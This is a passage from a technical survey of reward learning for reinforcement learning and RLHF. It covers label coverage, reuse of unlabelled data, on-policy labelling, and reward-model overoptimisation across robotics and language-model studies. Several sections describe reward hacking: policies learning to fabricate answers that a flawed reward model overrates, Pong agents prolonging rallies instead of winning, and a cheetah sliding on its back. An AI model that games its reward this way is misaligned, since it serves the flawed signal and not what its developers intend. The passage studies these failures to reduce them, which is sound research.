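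Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a measure of coverage that suits this setting. Let $\Sigma_D$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over a dataset, and $\Sigma_{\pi^*}$ the same average over the states and actions of the best policy. With a single starting state, the feature coverage of the dataset is the largest number $C^\dagger$ for which

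$$v^\top \Sigma_D\, v \;\ge\; C^\dagger\, v^\top \Sigma_{\pi^*} v \quad\text{for every vector } v.$$

Each $v$ defines a combination of features, and $v^\top\Sigma v$ is the mean square of that combination. $C^\dagger$ is small if some combination has a large mean square in the states the best policy visits but a small one in the data. Unlike with $C(\pi)$, higher values are better. If half the car labels are at (1,0), half are at (0,1), and the best policy is always at (1,1), then $C^\dagger = 1/4$. If all the labels are at (1,0), then $C^\dagger = 0$.

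The labels can't determine the reward when a relevant feature never varies among them. Suppose a third feature equals 1 when a pedestrian is in the road, and every labelled clip shows an empty road. A weight of −10 on this feature fits the labels as well as 0 or +10. Fitting methods that favour small weights, including the regression Hu and colleagues use, set it to 0. The reward model then scores driving towards a pedestrian the same as driving on an empty road. Testing it on held-back clips of empty roads would not reveal the error, and labelling more such clips would not correct it.

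Two features can also vary together. If every labelled car is either moving in its lane or parked off the road, the labels determine only the sum of the two features' weights, so the score of a car moving outside its lane is still unknown.

Comparisons require a more careful choice of clips than marks do, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' features. Comparing (1,0) with (0,1) gives information only about $\theta_1-\theta_2$. Determining both weights takes another comparison, such as one between either clip and a parked car at (0,0). A feature that is the same in both clips of every pair has no effect on the predicted choices, even if it varies from pair to pair. The reward model can therefore learn the weight on pedestrians only if the labellers compare some pairs in which one clip has a pedestrian and the other doesn't.

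All this assumes that the effects of the features add up. If a linear reward model learns that driving fast on a motorway and driving slowly past a school are both fine, it can also give a good score to driving fast past a school. A neural network could represent the exception, but nothing in the data makes it do so unless the combination is labelled.

### What unlabelled recordings can add

Hu and colleagues analyse offline reinforcement learning, in which the policy learns from a fixed log and cannot try anything out. They assume that both the reward and the environment's dynamics are linear in the same $d$ known features. Write $N_0$ and $C_0^\dagger$ for the number of labelled steps and their feature coverage, and $N_1$ and $C_1^\dagger$ for the unlabelled ones. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the true reward lost relative to the best policy is

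$$\underbrace{\frac{r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0^\dagger+N_1C_1^\dagger}}}_{\text{dynamics}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0^\dagger}}}_{\text{reward}}.$$

Unlabelled steps reduce only the dynamics error. If $N_1C_1^\dagger$ is 99 times $N_0C_0^\dagger$, the dynamics error falls to a tenth of its value with labelled data alone. With unlimited unlabelled data, only the reward error remains, so the labels still have to cover the features that matter to a good policy. The dynamics error has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so unlabelled recordings help most in long tasks. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of guarantee beyond linear functions.

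The bound requires the labels to cover only the best policy, although they normally have to cover the trained policy as well. Hu and colleagues avoid the second requirement with a pessimistic algorithm, which lowers the reward wherever the labels leave it uncertain, so training is less likely to steer the policy toward overestimated rewards. An algorithm that uses the predicted rewards unchanged does not have this guarantee.

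### A robot arm with a few labelled episodes

Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, tested whether a policy can learn from unlabelled states, using a simulated robot arm that received images from two cameras. The four tasks were putting an object into a box, inserting one, sliding one and stacking a banana. Each task had a log of about 8,000 episodes by scripted, random and trained policies and by human demonstrators. The researchers used the simulator's true reward to label every time step as solved or unsolved in only 16 to 47 successful episodes per task. They then trained a reward model, scored the entire log with it, and trained a policy on the whole log.

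The resulting policies came close to those trained on the true reward, but only when the reward model also learned from unlabelled episodes. The researchers treated every step of those episodes as unsolved, which was wrong for the ones that had succeeded. A reward model trained on the labelled episodes alone did much worse, and on some tasks its policy was no better than one that imitated the demonstrations. Labelling up to eight times as many episodes helped this model, but seldom enough to match the one that also used unlabelled episodes, for which the extra labels made little difference.

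Rough labels on a wide range of states were more useful here than exact labels on a narrow range. A likely explanation is that the marked episodes were all successes, so the narrow model was never trained on most of the ways an attempt can fail.

With 181 to 371 episodes marked only as successful overall, a reward model that repeatedly refined its estimates of when the success occurred also led to policies close to the true-reward level on several tasks. Konyushkova and colleagues concluded that a team with 200 to 300 demonstrations does not need to mark individual steps. The training sets understate the labelling required, because the researchers annotated another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose between reward models. Adding these to the episodes marked step by step gives 95 to 117 episodes, still under 1.5% of the log.

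### How good does the reward model have to be?

Konyushkova and colleagues also found that reward models did not have to be perfect. Models that classified steps more accurately tended to produce better policies, but some that scored low on the insertion task still gave useful training signals.

The policy's tolerance of errors in the reward depended on the algorithm. The researchers used critic-regularised regression, which imitates the actions in the log and gives more weight to those with a high estimated value. Errors in the reward can shift those weights, but they can't easily push the policy towards actions outside the log. When the researchers switched to D4PG, another offline algorithm, the true reward still produced reasonable policies on two tasks, but the learned reward didn't produce a useful policy on any task.

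A good policy is weak evidence of a good reward model. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that on many benchmark datasets, offline algorithms produce good, safe policies even when the reward is zero everywhere or is the negative of the true reward. These algorithms are pessimistic about anything outside the log, so the policy does best by staying within logged behaviour. If that behaviour is mostly competent, so is the policy. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gave every unlabelled step a reward of zero, with no reward model, and this often worked well. The reward did matter in the robot-arm experiment, where the same algorithm on the same log did clearly worse with the narrower reward model.

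Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of labelling one kind of behaviour and learning from another. They used 50 labelled trajectories of simulated walking robots, from either an expert policy or a random one, and added unlabelled steps from the other policy. A score of 100 is about expert level.

| Robot | Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Zero reward on unlabelled steps | Learned reward | True reward |
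|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 15.8 |
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 18.1 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 22.6 |

A policy that learned from expert recordings came near expert level with labels only on random flailing. Labels on expert walking helped little when most of the recordings were random. However, policies trained on the learned reward outscored those trained on the true reward in three of the four rows, once by a factor of six, so these scores don't measure the reward model's accuracy. The expert recordings probably accounted for much of the policy's performance. But giving them a reward of zero ruined the policy, presumably because it made expert steps look worse than the labelled random ones.

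The group's results with a robot arm that opens and closes doors and drawers are easier to interpret. Policies trained only on a task's own labelled data scored an average of 52 over four tasks. Adding recordings from the other tasks, and using learned rewards for them, raised the average to 106, compared with 113 using true rewards. The score for closing a door rose from 0 to 111.

### Rescoring stored experience

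So far the reward model has stayed fixed while the policy learned. When labelling continues during training, the reward model changes, and the rewards stored with old experience become out of date.

Suppose the first version of a reward model mistakenly gives a reward of 1 to an action in some state, and the agent takes that action 900 times. New labels correct the reward to 0, and the agent takes the action another 100 times. An algorithm that learns from all 1,000 stored steps will fit an average reward of 0.9, and the policy will keep favouring an action that the current reward model scores at 0.

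Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and throw the rest away. That wastes a lot of data. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the old experience and rescored it. Their system works in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores each step in a replay buffer, the collection of past experience from which the policy learns.
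2. At intervals, a teacher compares pairs of short clips from the buffer, and the system updates the reward model.
3. The new reward model recomputes the reward of every step in the buffer.
4. The policy trains on random samples from the buffer, and the loop starts again.

Recomputing the rewards takes only computing time. It also lets the policy learn from experience collected before the first label. PEBBLE begins with 10,000 steps of exploration without any task reward, and those steps become ordinary training data once a reward model can score them.

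On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE used 1,400 comparisons from a scripted teacher and matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. An on-policy version of Christiano and colleagues' method did not match its own algorithm trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Lee and colleagues also added PEBBLE's components one at a time on a four-legged walking task. Rescoring alone improved performance significantly, and the initial exploration improved it further.

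*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) later gave both methods the same initial exploration. PEBBLE still did better in most environments, which suggests that reusing old experience accounts for part of its advantage, although the underlying algorithms also differ. Both methods often performed poorly when the simulated teacher gave wrong answers, for instance by reversing 10% of its choices. Rescoring does not protect against this, because it applies the errors a reward model learns from wrong labels to old experience, just as it applies corrections.

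### Prompts without preference labels

In the usual formalism, a language model's episode has a single step, so there are no dynamics to learn. Unlabelled prompts still help because the policy is fitted to a limited sample of prompts and has to respond well to prompts outside it. The reward model can score the policy's responses to new prompts, which gives the policy more to learn from.

Developers have trained policies on unlabelled prompts since the early days of RLHF for chatbots. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, cite InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, as a system whose policy training used a separate set of prompts without preference labels. Such prompts are easy to obtain, and one public collection has a million from real users. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports training policies on 1.25 million prompts,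 each paired with a reference response, in a set built without human annotators.

Li, Xu and Yu separate three sources of error. Without a KL penalty, their bound on the true reward lost relative to the best policy is

$$2\varepsilon_r + 2\varepsilon_s + 2\varepsilon_a.$$

Here $\varepsilon_r$ is the reward model's largest error on any prompt and response, $\varepsilon_s$ is the error from using a finite set of prompts to represent all prompts, and $\varepsilon_a$ is the error from using a finite set of responses to each prompt. A method that trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), has all three errors. A reward model can score as many fresh responses as compute allows, which removes $\varepsilon_a$. Extra unlabelled prompts shrink $\varepsilon_s$. Neither step changes $\varepsilon_r$, which depends only on the labels.

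Li, Xu and Yu tested this on three small artificial problems with a known reward. In two of them, the reward was linear, the policy chose from four actions, and the reward model learned from 20 labelled comparisons. In the third, small neural networks represented both the reward model and the policy, with ten actions and 50 comparisons. The table shows the true reward lost relative to the best policy, so lower is better.

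| Problem | DPO on labelled pairs | Reward model, labelled prompts | Reward model, ten times as many unlabelled prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward model share features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, policy and reward model use different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear problems, nearly all the improvement came from scoring new responses to the labelled prompts. Adding new prompts removed only about 5% of the remaining loss in those problems, but 43% with neural networks. Using twice as many prompts as comparisons was enough to get most of that 43% reduction. The averages exclude the best and worst of ten runs.

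These problems are far simpler than language. They also favour the method because the labelled and unlabelled prompts came from the same uniform distribution, so the reward model never had to score an unfamiliar kind of prompt.

Results with real language models are less encouraging. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), adding newly collected prompts to the training set did not improve the policy. The researchers then selected prompts where the reward model gave the policy's answers low scores, reasoning that these are harder to learn from and less open to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. A high score may mean that the policy already answers the prompt well or that the reward model is wrong about it, and in either case training on that prompt is of little use.

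### Separating the prompts from the policy

When the labelled prompts and the training prompts are of different kinds, the reward model faces a shift that has nothing to do with how the policy changes. Tang, Chen and He separate the two in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Let $\rho_{\text{label}}$ be the distribution of labelled prompts and $\rho$ the distribution of prompts the policy receives, and let the labelled responses come from the reference policy. The ratio inside the coverage coefficient is then a product:

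$$w(x,y) = \frac{\rho(x)}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Squaring it, averaging over the labelled data and replacing the policy's contribution by its largest value on any prompt gives

$$C(\pi) \le C_{\text{prompt}}\,C_{\text{pol}}(\pi), \qquad C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{\rho(x)^2}{\rho_{\text{label}}(x)}}.$$

The policy factor $C_{\text{pol}}$ is the coverage coefficient for responses alone, on the prompt where it is worst.

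Suppose 90% of the labelled prompts are chat and 10% are code, while the policy trains on equal amounts of each, and the prompts within each kind are distributed alike. Then

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{0.9}+\frac{0.5^2}{0.1}} = \frac53.$$

The reward model can have a larger error on the policy's prompts than on the labelled mix even before the policy has changed. Suppose it is exact on chat and overrates every code answer by 0.32. Its root-mean-square error on the labelled mix is 0.1, but its average error on the policy's prompts is 0.16, close to the upper bound of 0.17.

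| Share of code among labelled prompts | Prompt factor when half the training prompts are code |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.15 |
| 10% | 1.67 |
| 1% | 5.03 |
| 0% | Infinite |

The product can overstate the danger because it is calculated as if the policy drifts most where labels are scarcest. With the same 90/10 split, if the policy's factor is 3 on code and 1.2 on chat, the true coefficient is 4.8, just under the bound of 5. If the two factors are swapped, the bound is still 5 but the true coefficient is 2.5. Drift on a thinly labelled kind of prompt therefore deserves more attention than equal drift elsewhere.

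A KL penalty limits the policy factor but not the prompt factor, which is still 5/3 in this example even when the policy is identical to the reference policy. However, the prompt factor is much easier to fix in advance. The policy's responses depend on a reward model that does not yet exist, but developers usually have the training prompts before they collect labels. Drawing the labelled prompts from the same pool brings the factor down to 1. In robotics this works only for the starting states and the choice of tasks, because the policy's own actions determine which states follow.

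The result requires every prompt the policy may receive to have some chance of being labelled, and the zero in the last row of the table violates this condition. If labellers saw no code, the bound doesn't limit the reward model's error on code, and only generalisation from other prompts can keep that error small. Chat labels may teach the reward model that clear explanations are good, and this probably carries over to code. But if no labelled pair contrasted a program that runs with one that crashes, the labels don't determine the value of working code, and the policy may learn to write well-explained programs that fail.

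*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) measured the effect of mismatched prompts while using the same model to write the responses. Training on preference data for real users' prompts led to higher rewards and win rates on held-out real prompts than training on data for synthetic prompts. This comparison does not isolate the reward model's effect, because a policy trained on synthetic prompts could do worse on real ones even with perfect rewards.

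*RewardBench 2* (2025) comes closer to isolating it. The researchers trained policies with 17 reward models, starting every policy from the same language model and using the same training prompts. The policies did significantly worse when the reward model had learned only from a different preference collection, although two collections may differ in their responses and judgements as well as their prompts. The drop was largest when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy. In that case, many reward models with top scores on the benchmark failed to improve the policy. Neither the prompt factor nor the policy factor measures that kind of mismatch.

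## Should labels be collected from the policy as it improves?

Matching the labelled responses to the policy's own is harder than matching the prompts. On-policy labelling deals with this by collecting labels in rounds, each on responses from the current policy.

### How the loop works

1. The developer runs the current policy and records what it does.
2. Labellers compare pairs of clips or responses from these recordings.
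3. The developer retrains the reward model with the new labels.
4. The policy trains against the new reward model for a while, and the loop starts again.

In the earlier example with an ordinary, a good and a fabricated answer, the reward model overrates the fabricated one. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the optimised policy fabricates 78% of the time. About 348 of 1,000 pairs drawn from this policy compare the fabricated answer with another one, up from about 2 with the reference policy. If these comparisons correct the reward model's scores and the developer trains again from the reference policy with the same penalty, the new policy gives the good answer 86% of the time, and the true reward rises from 0.15 to 0.67. However, the developer gets these labels only after a policy has learned the bad behaviour, which is acceptable in a laboratory but much less so for a car on a public road.

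The developer also has to decide whether to keep using old labels. The corrected policy fabricates about seven times in a billion, so the next batch of labels will almost certainly contain no fabrications. A new reward model trained only on that batch may overrate fabrications again, because nothing in the batch counts against them, and the policy would then go back to fabricating as before. Training on the old and new labels together prevents this.

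After each reward model update, training can continue from the latest policy or restart from the reference policy. Continuing preserves the policy's progress but also the bad behavior it has learned. If training restarts, the policy has to relearn everything and passes through the early states again, so the reward model has to remain accurate on those states too.

The loop need not converge. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) calls a reward model performatively stable if retraining it on the behaviour of its own optimised policy gives the same model back. A known theorem guarantees convergence to such a model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex, and if a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The last condition generally fails here. In the example, with almost no penalty, lowering the fabricated answer's score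 from 0.71 to 0.69 puts it just below the good answer's 0.7, and the policy switches from always fabricating to never fabricating.

### Labels gathered only at the start

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training against their usual method of collecting them throughout. The labels came from the true reward instead of from people. They reported the results as learning curves and highlighted how poorly the agents performed when all their labels came early.

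The failure on Pong, a table-tennis game won by the first side to reach 21 points, is the most informative. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An endless rally has a true score of 0. Christiano and colleagues explained that the states an agent visits change during training, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. This explanation fits Pong because an untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little that scoring is good.

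These agents started from random weights, so their early behaviour had almost nothing in common with competent play. A pretrained language model already produces some good answers, so the same mistake may do less harm there.

### Asking about recent behaviour

Collecting labels throughout training does not ensure that they concern the current policy. PEBBLE, which rescores stored experience whenever the reward model changes, also draws its comparisons from that store. A labeller may therefore be judging behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this problem. (They are a different team from the one behind *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing*.)

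In one experiment, an agent had to cross a square from (1,1) to (10,10), moving at most one unit along each axis per step. The true reward was minus the distance to the goal. The labeller answered only eight questions, each comparing two five-step clips. PEBBLE chose the clips at random from past experience, by disagreement between several copies of the reward model, or from the agent's most recent behaviour. The random and disagreement methods mostly picked clips from parts of the square that the current policy did not visit. Labels there might make the reward model more accurate on average over the whole square, but they did little to help the agent improve next. The agent learned significantly better when the clips came from its recent behaviour.

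The same thing happened on three simulated walking and running tasks. The clips PEBBLE selected were unlikely under the current policy. Restricting the questions to recent clips, with no other change, improved performance considerably.

Hu and colleagues built this restriction into a method called QPA. PEBBLE drew its questions from the last 100 trajectories, while QPA draws them from the last 10 on the walking and running tasks and the last 30 or 60 on the manipulation tasks. QPA also changes what the policy learns from. While labelling continues, half of each training batch comes from the whole store of experience and half from the recent trajectories, where the reward model has just received labels. QPA also cuts each labelled pair of clips into many shorter pairs with the same label.

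An error bound motivates the method. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average absolute error on the states and actions that the policy visits, and $\alpha$ the average error in estimating long-term value from the learned reward. Then the estimate $\hat Q$ differs from the policy's true long-term value $Q^\pi$ by at most

$$\|Q^{\pi} - \hat Q\|_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

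where the left side is also an average over the policy's visits, and $d^\pi$ has to be the long-run distribution for the argument to go through. Errors in places the policy never visits do not appear. However, the bound concerns how well the algorithm evaluates the current policy. To improve that policy, the algorithm also has to judge actions that the policy rarely takes, and the bound says nothing about those.

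The main experiments covered six walking, running and standing tasks and three manipulation tasks. A script with access to the true reward answered the questions. The table gives average scores for the first six tasks and success rates for the last three. SURF extends PEBBLE with machine-made labels. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
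|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, run | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, run | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walk | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, run | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, stand | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlock a door | 2,000 | 74% | 51% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |
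| Open a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three label-based methods on every task. The manipulation results are weak evidence because each average comes from five runs that varied a lot. For example, the success rate for unlocking a door had a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points with both PEBBLE and QPA. The table also compares whole methods, so it cannot isolate the effect of the choice of questions. When the researchers added QPA's components one at a time, recent questions alone helped, and combining them with the half-and-half replay helped most.

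Spending some labels on older behaviour, in case it contains something good, can hurt performance. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the entire store, performance on the walking and running tasks declined. They argue that such questions include high-reward behaviour only by chance. Drawing questions from only the last five trajectories did not always give better results than using the last ten, possibly because the clips were too similar for a comparison to be informative.

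QPA trains the reward model on all the old labels as well as the new ones. The experiment therefore supports directing new questions at current behaviour, but gives no reason to discard old answers. It used a scripted labeller that made no mistakes. In a small test with 100 comparisons made by people, QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE on the cheetah task. The people were better judges than the script, which rewarded only forward speed and so rated a cheetah sliding forward while lying down above one standing still. The agent trained on the script's answers sometimes rolled over.

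### Refreshing the reward model of a language model

With language models, developers usually collect labels in large batches. In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic updated the reward model and the policy roughly once a week. According to Wolf and colleagues, it did this to fix the reward model's unreliability at high scores, where data were scarce, and it restarted the policy from the supervised model each time. In its 2024 work on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model, DeepSeek instead updated the existing reward model on new samples mixed with 10% old data and continued with the latest policy.

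Wolf and colleagues compared such choices in a controlled experiment. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in a follow-up. Each round included 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning with a very weak KL penalty.

After the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. After four rounds, with the policy restarted from the reference each time, the score stayed positive at high KL divergence however the researchers combined the labels. This was true even when they kept only the newest 1,000 comparisons, which gave the reward model no more training data than in the first round, so the improvement cannot come from a larger training set. The source of the labels is the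 likely reason, although this version had four runs and most others had eight.

Pooling the labels from all rounds did best, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Training on a fixed-size sample drawn from all rounds did only slightly better than training on the newest labels alone, so most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having four times as much data. The developer has already paid for the old labels, so reusing them adds only computing time, which grows with each round. The researchers did not train on 4,000 labels collected from the reference policy at the start, so it is unclear how much of the pooled result depends on the labels being on-policy.

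The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging the networks' weights. With the small reward models, averaging gave no significant gain over using the latest one. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest performed nearly as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round.

The policy's starting point mattered more, and restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, its responses became less varied, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round, even with an updated reward model. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights produced steady improvement, but runs that had gone badly wrong did not recover. A better reward model may therefore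 not repair a policy damaged by training with an earlier reward model.

The improvements shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also found that, in every round, the distributions of learned and gold scores grew more alike at first and then moved apart again at high KL divergence. Each batch of labels covers outputs from the policy at the time of collection, and a long enough training run moves the policy away from those outputs. Relabelling between rounds does not help if most of this drift happens within a round.

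### How better policies can produce better labels

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that when labels are collected on-policy, each improvement in the policy can make the next batch of labels more informative. The paper analyses an on-policy version of DPO, so its theorems do not cover a separately trained reward model.

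They assume that the target policy differs from the reference only through known features of the responses. Let $\mathbb{V}(\pi)$ be the covariance matrix of these features among the responses $\pi$ gives to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Their coverage measure is the smallest $C$ for which

$$v^\top \mathbb{V}(\pi^*)\,v \le C\; v^\top \mathbb{V}(\pi)\,v \quad \text{for every vector } v,$$

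where $\pi^*$ is the target policy and $\pi$ the policy that writes the responses for labelling. If the target's responses vary in some feature and the sampled ones hardly do, $C$ is large. The measure uses variation within a prompt because comparisons depend only on differences.

Let $r_k$ be the distance between the policy's parameters and the target's after $k$ rounds. With $n$ new comparisons per round, the theory gives, apart from logarithms,

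$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{c}{n}\,C(r_k).$$

Here $c$ depends on the problem, and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of any policy within distance $r$ of the target, which can be as large as $e^{2r}$. Suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$ and $c/n = 0.001$. A policy that starts at distance 3.4 from the target is at distance 0.95 after one round, 0.08 after two and 0.03 after three, because $C$ improves from about 900 to 7 to 1.2. If every label came from the initial policy, $C$ would stay at about 900, and by the same formula it would take about 760 batches to get equally close.

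Kim and colleagues prove that, in general, learning only from the initial policy's responses can require a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the target. Apart from constants and minor factors, on-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ limits how far away the target can be. The first batch still has to contain roughly $C$ comparisons, so if the initial policy almost never produces the relevant kind of response, finding one still takes many comparisons.

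Under an additional assumption about how fast coverage improves, the analysis also suggests that it is best to collect large batches of labels early, when coverage is poor, and another large batch at the end, when precision matters. Smaller batches suffice in between. Christiano and colleagues collected labels at a falling rate, which matches this schedule except for the large final batch.

Experiments with real language models also suggest that collecting labels from the policy as it improves helps. Kim and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model, using another model's scores as labels. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 32.0% to 41.3%, while three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%. In a summarisation experiment, on-policy training continued to improve over five rounds, while training on the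 first round's data stalled after one pass and sometimes got worse. But the on-policy versions received fresh labels every round, so they had several times as many in total. These comparisons hold the amount of training roughly equal, but a developer short of labels would want one that holds the number of labels equal.

### What the policy stops showing to labellers

The main objection is that the policy determines what labellers see. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that when a reward model learns from the policy's samples, features it overrates become more common in the data and features it underrates disappear. Errors can accumulate, and feedback can no longer correct them once the policy stops producing varied alternatives.

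The three-response example shows this imbalance. On-policy labelling corrected the overrated fabrication quickly because the policy produced it so often. But when the reward model underrates the good answer, scoring it 0.4 when the ordinary answer scores 0.5, only a comparison between those two answers can correct the mistake.

| Where the pairs come from | Useful comparisons per 1,000 |
|---|---|
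| Reference policy | 180 |
| Optimised policy, penalty coefficient 0.05 | 29 |
| Optimised policy, penalty coefficient 0.02 | 1.5 |

The regret bound has one coverage coefficient for the trained policy and another for the better policy that training should have found. On-policy labels reduce the first coefficient but can increase the second, because the current policy may have stopped producing the responses that the better policy would give. Comparisons also become uninformative if the policy always gives the same answer, since both responses in every pair are identical.

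Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI labeller's judgements can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour. Their convergence proofs assume that the labeller follows the true preferences. If it doesn't, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences instead, and more rounds bring it closer to them.

Good responses can disappear even when every reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, analysed REINFORCE, the basic method behind the algorithms most widely used to train language models. They measure response coverage by

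$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\text{best responses}\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average number of samples needed to see a best response, so lower values are better.

Training can make a policy less likely to give its best answer even as its average reward rises. Suppose a policy gives the best answer, with reward 1, 20% of the time, and a decent answer, with reward 0.9, 60% of the time. The remaining 20% is spread over 200 useless answers with reward 0. REINFORCE changes each answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average reward of 0.74. That product is $0.6 \times 0.16 = 0.096$ for the decent answer and $0.2 \times 0.26 = 0.052$ for the best one. With a step size of 0.2, one exact update raises the average reward from 0.740 to 0.742 but lowers the best answer's probability from 20% to 19.94%. The decent answer's score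 rises faster because that answer is more common, so some probability shifts to it from the best answer.

Here the dip would be slight and temporary, but Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which it is enormous. The initial policy needs at most 6 samples on average to find the best response. The average reward improves throughout training, but this number becomes exponential in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall in reward that the developer will accept. Training then stalls, because a response that almost never appears has almost no influence on the updates. This happens even with exact gradients. A KL penalty towards the initial policy does not prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is also too weak to protect the best response in time.

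The paper takes rewards as given and does not discuss labelling, so applying its result to labels is an inference. If the policy now produces a best response only once in 10,000 samples, a batch of 1,000 on-policy responses has a 90% chance of containing none. Labellers then cannot rate such a response for the reward model's training data. The construction is a worst case. Huang and colleagues expect the problem to occur in more complicated settings, but the theorem does not show how often it occurs in practice.

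### Keeping a second source of labels

The easiest safeguard is to pool old labels with new ones. In the example with the underrated good answer, a batch of 1,000 pairs from the reference policy would contain about 180 useful comparisons, and pooling keeps them in the dataset when the policy narrows. Pooling cannot help with responses that were rare in every batch.

A developer can also keep drawing new pairs from a broader source. Suppose half the labelled responses come from the current policy and half from the reference policy. The labelled distribution then gives every response at least half the probability that either policy does, so

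$$C(\hat\pi) \le \sqrt2, \qquad C(\pi_b) \le \sqrt2\; C_{\text{ref}}(\pi_b),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_b$ the better one, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ the coefficient when all labels come from the reference policy. However far the current policy drifts, coverage of the better policy is at most 41% worse than it was originally. With a penalty coefficient of 0.02, drawing half the pairs from each policy raises the number of useful comparisons from 1.5 to about 91 per 1,000.

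Kim and colleagues propose a stronger mixture, in which half the labelled responses come from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, computed in advance to cover all the known features. In their linear setting, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels no longer depends on how well the initial policy covers the target. Computing the fixed distribution requires the features and a separate optimisation for every prompt, and they did not test it in their experiments.

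This result can be reconciled with the QPA experiment, where using even 20% of the questions on older experience did harm, because the two concern different uses of labels. Older experience in QPA came from earlier, mostly worse versions of the same agent, and labellers had already judged samples of it. Labels were also scarce, with as few as 100 per task. A second source is more useful when it supplies responses that the current policy has stopped producing and that might be better. QPA relied on the policy to find new behaviour, using a learning algorithm that rewards varied actions. When Hu and colleagues removed that reward, performance suffered, so questions about recent behaviour work best if that behaviour still includes some exploration. The case for a mixture is stronger for a language model whose answers have become uniform, though no experiment described here has tested one with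 a retrained reward model and an equal number of labels.

Changing how the policy is trained can also preserve variety. Huang and colleagues recommend a strong KL penalty towards the most recent policy instead of the original one, with the reference reset at regular intervals. If the policy solves each stage accurately enough, then on most prompts it continues to produce best responses at least half as often as the initial policy did. This is guaranteed for at least 79% of prompts after 100 resets.

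Resets also weaken the overall restraint on the policy. After $T$ exact stages with penalty coefficient $\beta$,

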